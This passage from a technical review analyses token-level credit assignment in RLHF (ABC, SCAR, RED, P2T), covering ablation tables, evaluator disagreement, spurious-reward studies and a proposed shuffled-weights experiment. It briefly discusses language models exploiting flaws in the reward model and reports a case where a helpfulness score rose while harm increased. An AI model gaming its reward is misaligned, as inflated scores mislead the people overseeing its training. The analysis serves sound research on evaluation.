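All the scores in these tables come from the reward model that supplied the training reward. A higher score shows that training raised that score more effectively, which can also happen if the language model exploits a flaw in the reward model. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that ABC could make this problem worse because it improves optimization. They saw no sign of this but did not explore it fully.

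Judgments from other models provide a rough check on these scores. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, SCAR's lead of 2.75 on summaries corresponds to a 94 per cent chance that people prefer its summary, but Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred SCAR's summaries to those of the single-score model only 61.2 per cent of the time. On the instruction task, the lead of 0.38 corresponds to 59 per cent, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred SCAR's responses 56.3 per cent of the time. These conversions are approximate because an average lead can hide large differences between prompts. Even so, much of the increase in the summary score seems to reflect something that didn't make Gemini more likely to prefer the summaries.

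RED's results also depend on the evaluator. On summaries with LLaMA 3, RED raised the reward model's score from 1.88 to 1.99, but GPT-4 preferred the RED-trained model to the starting model 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 79.0 per cent for ordinary PPO. On Nectar with LLaMA 7B, evaluators other than the reward model also favoured RED. GPT-4 preferred RED's response in 33.0 per cent of comparisons and PPO's in 19.5 per cent, with the rest ties. Human participants chose RED's responses 42.0 per cent of the time and PPO's 23.5 per cent. RED probably improved these responses, but the results don't show whether it assigned credit to the right tokens.

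In one experiment, RED raised one score while making the responses less safe. Li and colleagues used separate models to score helpfulness and harm, and trained on half the difference between the two. The table shows what happened when they combined RED with RLOO:

| LLaMA 7B, trained with RLOO | Helpfulness score | Harm score | Share of safe responses | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
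| Without RED | 1.33 | 0.85 | 44.2% | 0.24 |
| With RED | 2.27 | 2.05 | 37.0% | 0.11 |

The helpfulness score rose by 0.94, but the harm score rose by more, so the combined objective got worse. (The last column is our calculation.) Reporting only helpfulness would have made this look like a large success. With PPO on the same base model, however, RED improved both scores. GPT-4 also slightly preferred the RLOO model trained with RED, even though Li and colleagues had instructed it to prioritize harmlessness.

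An example from the same paper shows how a better response can contain new errors. When asked who the first king of Belgium was, the PPO model replied that Belgium has no king of its own. The model trained with RED correctly named Leopold I, but added that he led the Allied forces in 1815 and died in July 1865. In fact, Wellington and Blücher led the main Allied armies that defeated Napoleon that year, and Leopold died in December 1865. Li and colleagues present this response as an improvement, and it does answer the question correctly. But a higher overall rating doesn't mean that training penalized each false claim.

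### What P2T's ablations support

P2T has the most informative ablations, which are experiments that change one part of a method at a time. Its evaluation checks final answers, so it doesn't depend on the reward model. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and averaged its accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks, with eight responses to each problem.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
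|---|---|
| Final answer only | 48.0% |
| Final answer and step rewards | 50.6% |
| P2T, strength 0.25 | 53.5% |
| P2T, strength 0.5 (default) | 53.8% |
| P2T, strength 0.75 | 53.4% |
| P2T, strength 1.0 | 53.2% |
| P2T with signed influence | 52.6% |
| P2T, null token is the average of the vocabulary | 52.5% |
| P2T, null token is all zeros | 51.4% |
| P2T, null token marks the end of a turn | 50.3% |

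The first 2.6 points come from adding a process reward model, without dividing credit within steps. Only the next 3.2 points come from redistribution.

The results for different strengths are puzzling. At strength 0.25, the top-ups are half their default size, but accuracy is already 2.9 points higher than with step rewards alone. Making them four times as large lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points. Perhaps small top-ups on the right tokens are enough, and larger ones add as much noise as information. Or the run with only step rewards may have scored low by chance. Repeating that run several times and adding a run at strength 0.05 would help distinguish between these explanations.

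The signed version keeps more of the information in the influence estimates, so its credits should be more faithful if the signs are accurate. Yet it trained a slightly worse model. The signs may be too noisy to help, more faithful credit may not always produce a better model, or the 1.2-point difference may be within the variation between runs.

The strongest evidence that the weights matter comes from comparing null tokens. All four versions use the same step rewards, and the weights in each step sum to 1. If any uneven addition to the step rewards helped, using the end-of-turn token should have helped too, but accuracy was 0.3 points lower than with step rewards alone. Wu and colleagues suggest that this token is tied to whether a response is complete, which the reward model judges, so substituting it adds a signal instead of removing content. That is plausible, but they did not compare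 the four sets of weights with marked errors. The null tokens may also differ in how much they concentrate the weight on a few tokens, which alone could affect training.

The choice of process reward model affects accuracy about as much as the redistribution does. P2T reached 52.4 per cent with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B but only 50.0 per cent with a model from Skywork, which is less than the 50.6 per cent that step rewards alone achieved with the default model, ReasonFlux-PRM-7B. Comparing these accuracies with how well each of the three models finds first errors could begin to show whether localization is linked to training results, though three models are too few to establish a link.

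Wu and colleagues don't report repeated training runs or a control with shuffled weights. P2T beat final-answer rewards in all 40 comparisons across models and benchmarks, so its overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance. But those comparisons test step rewards and redistribution together. The ablation that separates them covers one model, with one figure for each setting.

There is also a discrepancy between two versions of the paper. The conference version by Wu and colleagues labels the 52.6 and 53.8 as two ways of estimating influence, not as signed and unsigned credit. It also gives a different formula for the token rewards:

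$$c_i = R + \omega R \, \frac{e^{I_i}}{\sum_j e^{I_j}}$$

Here $R$ is the step reward, $I_i$ is the influence of token $i$ and $\omega$ sets the strength. Under this formula, the tokens that raised the score most get the largest penalties in a bad step. In the earlier example, "It is Sydney." had a reward of −0.2 and influences of +0.2, +0.1, −0.6 and +0.1. With a strength of 0.5, the two formulas give:

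| | It | is | Sydney | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised version | −0.220 | −0.210 | −0.260 | −0.210 |
| Conference version | −0.231 | −0.228 | −0.214 | −0.228 |

The revised formula penalizes the wrong city most, while the conference formula penalizes it least. Yet both versions of the paper report the same accuracies for this model on the five benchmarks they share. One formula may be a misprint, but readers can't tell from the papers which one produced the results. If it was the conference formula, P2T achieved its gain while giving the smallest penalty to the token that lowered a bad step's score the most.

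### Gains that need no localization

Two of Li and colleagues' experiments separate training results from localization, although they had other purposes. In one, they spread the prompt's score evenly over the response's tokens and added it to RED's credits. Every token in a response got the same addition, so the ranking of the tokens, and therefore the AUC within the response, could not change. The test score still fell from 3.48 to 2.77, a drop of about a third of RED's lead over PPO. In the other, the noise test, RED still beat the single score with noise as large as the credits. The training result can therefore change a lot without any change in the ranking, and a gain can persist even if noise considerably damages the ranking.

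One reason is that rewards closer to a token are easier to learn from. In Li and colleagues' PPO settings, a reward counts 5 per cent less for each token between it and the token being updated, and the critic's estimates have to supply the rest. If the whole score arrives at the end of a 100-token response, 0.6 per cent of it reaches the first token directly, compared with about 20 per cent if the score is spread evenly across the tokens. Spreading the score therefore helps while the critic is still inaccurate.

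Chan and colleagues found that the critic's loss was much lower with ABC than with the single score, and suggest that this improved the updates. Part of that drop is automatic, because when the reward arrives gradually, less of it remains to be predicted later in the response, so the errors shrink too. Spreading the reward evenly across the response reduces the average squared size of the remaining reward to about a third of its original value. Comparing the critic's error with the size of what it has to predict would show whether it became more accurate.

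A redistribution rule can also make the updates larger. Early in training, the language model trained with RED moved away from its starting point much faster than the others, and Li and colleagues found that models with higher scores had generally moved further. A higher learning rate might have improved ordinary PPO too. Larger updates are a weaker explanation for the gains from ABC and SCAR, which scored higher than the single-score model at similar distances from the starting model.

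A credit on a token changes the model's preference for that token in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it, so the same credit has 70 times as much effect at a probability of 0.3 as at 0.99. If P2T's larger weights tend to fall on uncertain tokens, they could affect training far more than their small share of the total suggests. Uncertain tokens often include the decisive choices in a solution, so emphasizing them might help even if the weights don't distinguish right choices from wrong ones.

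Adding a reward model can help for a simpler reason. In GRPO, if all eight responses to a prompt have wrong final answers, they get the same outcome reward and the model learns nothing from them. P2T's step rewards still produce an update, so the model can learn from these prompts however credit is distributed within a step.

Length may also explain some gains. People and language models often prefer longer responses, and Li and colleagues describe several of RED's sample responses as more detailed than the alternatives. If a rule leads the model to write more, the model's score can rise even if it makes as many errors per sentence as before. A researcher can check this by comparing responses of similar length.

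A benchmark gain can also come from tuning, because a new method usually has more settings to tune. ABC, RED and SCAR all have a setting that mixes token credit with the original score, and Li and colleagues say that finding its best value takes several experiments. If a developer tries five values, runs each once and reports the best result, that result will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, even if the setting has no real effect. The single-score baseline doesn't have this setting, so it is run only once unless the developer tunes something else as carefully.

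### Random rewards for whole responses

Scores on mathematics benchmarks can rise even when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo models generally gained little or nothing from random rewards. Shao and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm strengthened behaviors the Qwen model already had, such as working through problems in code.

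Critics dispute how much this shows about reasoning. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) argues that several studies underestimated the models' accuracy before training. If so, some of the apparent gain might come from learning the expected answer format. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) finds signs that Qwen2.5 had already seen problems from MATH-500, and reports that random rewards did not reliably help on newly generated arithmetic problems.

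*Spurious Rewards* concerns whole-response rewards, so it doesn't show that random token credit would work. It matters for P2T because Wu and colleagues ran their main ablations on the same Qwen model. Every version in those ablations also had correct final-answer rewards, so a general benefit from training could not explain the differences between them. But a model that improves under random rewards is a poor choice for showing that a particular reward is accurate. P2T also raised the average accuracy of LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct from 26.4 to 35.8 per cent. Repeating the ablation on that model would show how much of that gain came from redistribution.

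### An experiment that isolates placement

A decisive test would keep the credits the same and change only their positions. For P2T, a researcher would calculate the weights in each step as usual, then train separate models with different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Which token gets which weight | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Every token gets the same weight | Whether uneven weights help at all |
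| P2T | The usual weights | The method's ordinary result |
| Shuffled | The usual weights in random order | Whether P2T's placement helps |
| Matched shuffle | Weights move only between similar tokens | Whether P2T does more than emphasize certain kinds of token |
| Known errors | The largest weights go to the wrong tokens | How much accurate placement could help |

Every row has the same total reward in each step, and all rows except the first use the same set of weights. The matched shuffle would move weights only between tokens of the same kind, such as two numbers, that have similar probabilities under the language model. This keeps the emphasis on uncertain numbers but removes any information about which number is wrong. The researcher should also record how far each model moves from its starting point, because the same weights in different positions can produce updates of different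 sizes.

For the last row, the researcher needs error labels for responses that the model writes during training. Errors planted in fixed responses would not be enough, because GRPO trains the model on its own responses. Long multiplication would be a convenient task, since a program can check every digit.

The same design works for ABC and SCAR, with credits shuffled across the whole response instead of within a step. For RED, the researcher should compare how quickly the models learn as well as their final accuracy, because with an ordinary policy gradient, where RED places credit affects only the noise. Shuffling would also break the cancellation that makes RED unbiased, so a worse result could come from the new bias rather than poorer localization.

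The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If we assume that accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about 5 runs per arrangement would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting P2T's reported gain of 3.2 points. Detecting the 1.2-point difference between the signed and unsigned versions would take about 25 runs per arrangement. The researcher should fix the settings in advance or give every arrangement the same tuning budget.

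The evaluation should not use the reward model from training, or another model trained on the same preferences. For mathematics, checking the final answer is a good start, but a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so people should also check the reasoning in a sample of solutions. For chatbots, annotators who don't know which model wrote each response could mark factual errors and rate the response separately. Otherwise, ratings could improve because the responses are more pleasant, even if they contain just as many errors.

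Localization should be measured on responses from the start, middle and end of training, because a model may soon stop making obvious mistakes and make only ones that the credit rule can't find. An AUC of 0.8 at the start could then fall to 0.6 while the model is still learning. If the training benefit shrinks at the same time, that would support a link between localization and the benefit, although training gains usually slow anyway. The shuffled runs would show how much slowing to expect.

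If P2T beats both shuffled versions and the known-error version does better still, accurate placement helps and a better credit rule should help more. If P2T beats only the ordinary shuffle, its advantage probably comes from emphasizing uncertain or important kinds of token. If the known-error version does no better than the shuffled ones, even perfect placement adds little to this kind of training. If P2T beats both shuffled versions but its AUC is near 0.5, its weights are useful for some reason other than finding errors.

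A smaller version of the experiment would fill the main gap in P2T's evidence. It would compare three conditions, step rewards, the usual weights and shuffled weights, with five runs of each, for a total of 15 training runs of 500 to 1,000 steps. Shuffling the weights requires only a small change to the code.
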